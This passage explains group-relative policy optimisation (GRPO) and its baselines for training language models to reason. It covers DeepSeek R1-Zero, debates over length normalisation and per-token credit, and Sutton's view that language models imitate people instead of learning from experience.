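The group mean is a baseline in Williams's sense, except that it includes the answer's own reward, and a baseline must not depend on the action. The leave-one-out method, which *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) uses, avoids this by comparing each answer's reward with the average of the others. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the first answer's baseline is ⅓ and its advantage is ⅔. Subtracting the mean of all four gives ½, which is ¾ of ⅔. For a group of *G* answers, subtracting the full mean always gives (*G* − 1)/*G* times the leave-one-out advantage, so including the answer's own reward has the same effect as a slightly smaller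 step size. The group's rewards directly measure how hard each question is, which the critic had to learn to predict.

In January 2025 DeepSeek used the method at scale to train R1-Zero, with rewards computed by fixed rules. The training used no reward model and, at this stage, no examples of worked reasoning. The model's accuracy on the AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Such rules also save the cost of collecting human judgements, as *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) notes, but they work only where a program can check the answer. In September 2026, *CRAFT* called GRPO the de facto choice for training models to reason.

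### Disputes over group methods

Researchers disagree about most of the details, including how to treat the length of answers. The original GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so with an advantage of −1, each token of a wrong answer gets a weight of −0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. The model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty by making its wrong answers longer. *OR Else* (2026) reports that a variant called Dr. GRPO corrects this bias and uses fewer tokens for the same results.

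Dividing by the standard deviation is also open to question, because Williams's theory doesn't call for it. In the table, the correct answer to the hardest question has an advantage of 2.65, but subtracting the mean alone would give 0.875. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) explains the division as a way to put questions of different difficulty on the same scale. REINFORCE++, as described in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), rescales advantages over the whole batch instead of question by question. That paper also follows recent practice in dropping the KL penalty, partly to encourage exploration.

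The choice of baseline may matter less than these debates suggest. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the group mean with a constant. With a baseline of 0, the model learns only from correct answers, and with a baseline of 1, only from wrong ones. Both did about as well as standard GRPO. Williams's mathematics predicts this for large batches, which average out the noise from a poor baseline. Zhu and colleagues had found in 2025 that learning only from wrong answers worked better, and the two results have not been reconciled.

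A more basic objection is that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so one false step in a proof counts against all the good ones. The same objection applied to REINFORCE with whole episodes. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives this limit from the policy gradient theorem and argues that GRPO suits short tasks but breaks down in reasoning with many steps. It suggests more frequent rewards or a separate baseline for each token, restoring part of the critic's role. R1-Zero's gains came from problems that take many steps, so the flaw slows learning but does not prevent it.

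Group baselines have also been applied to older reinforcement-learning tasks. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) used them in place of a critic on standard benchmarks and matched or exceeded PPO, though the method works best where many simulations can run in parallel.

Researchers also dispute whether such training teaches a model anything new. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that trained models beat the base models they started from when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had hundreds of attempts. This suggested that the training had mostly made the models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve. A group at Nvidia replied the same year that, with much longer training, a model solved problems its base model never solved. Both groups used small models, so their results are weak evidence of what the largest ones gain.

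### People or experience

When Barto and Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award in March 2025, descendants of their methods were helping to train the world's best-known AI systems. Sutton does not think those systems are what he and Barto were aiming for. In their joint interview with Communications of the ACM, he says that language models learn from human data rather than from experience. In his view, they mimic people, have no goals of their own and can tell true from false only by what people have told them. He accepts that developers use reinforcement learning as a tool in RLHF and in processes that he says people wrongly call reasoning.

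Sutton made the case at greater length that September on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel later published a reply arguing that imitation and reinforcement learning are compatible, since a model can start from human text and then learn by reward. He pointed out that AlphaGo became superhuman even though it began with human games. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, objected that animals don't learn everything from experience either. A newborn zebra can run within an hour or so because evolution has prepared its brain, and Karpathy sees training on human text as a crude substitute for evolution.

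Go also offers evidence for Sutton's view. AlphaGo Zero, which saw no human games, won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. But even random players finish a game of Go and one of them wins, so a program can receive rewards before it has learned anything. A language model that had not learned from human text would almost never receive a reward. If it chose tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts.

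Sutton's description fits the first stage of training well, and it largely fits RLHF, where the reward imitates human judgement. It fits GRPO with checked answers less well, because the model tries an answer, receives only a score for it and adjusts. Sutton uses this kind of evaluative feedback to define reinforcement learning. People still choose the questions and write the rules for checking the answers, but that does not make the training imitation, any more than learning Go is imitation because people wrote its rules.

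His complaint that deep networks don't learn continually is harder to answer. He says a network has to learn and then stay frozen. The pole balancer of 1983, by contrast, kept learning while it did its job. He is working on this problem starting from the simplest case, linear supervised learning, which is the first of twelve steps in a research programme called the Alberta Plan.
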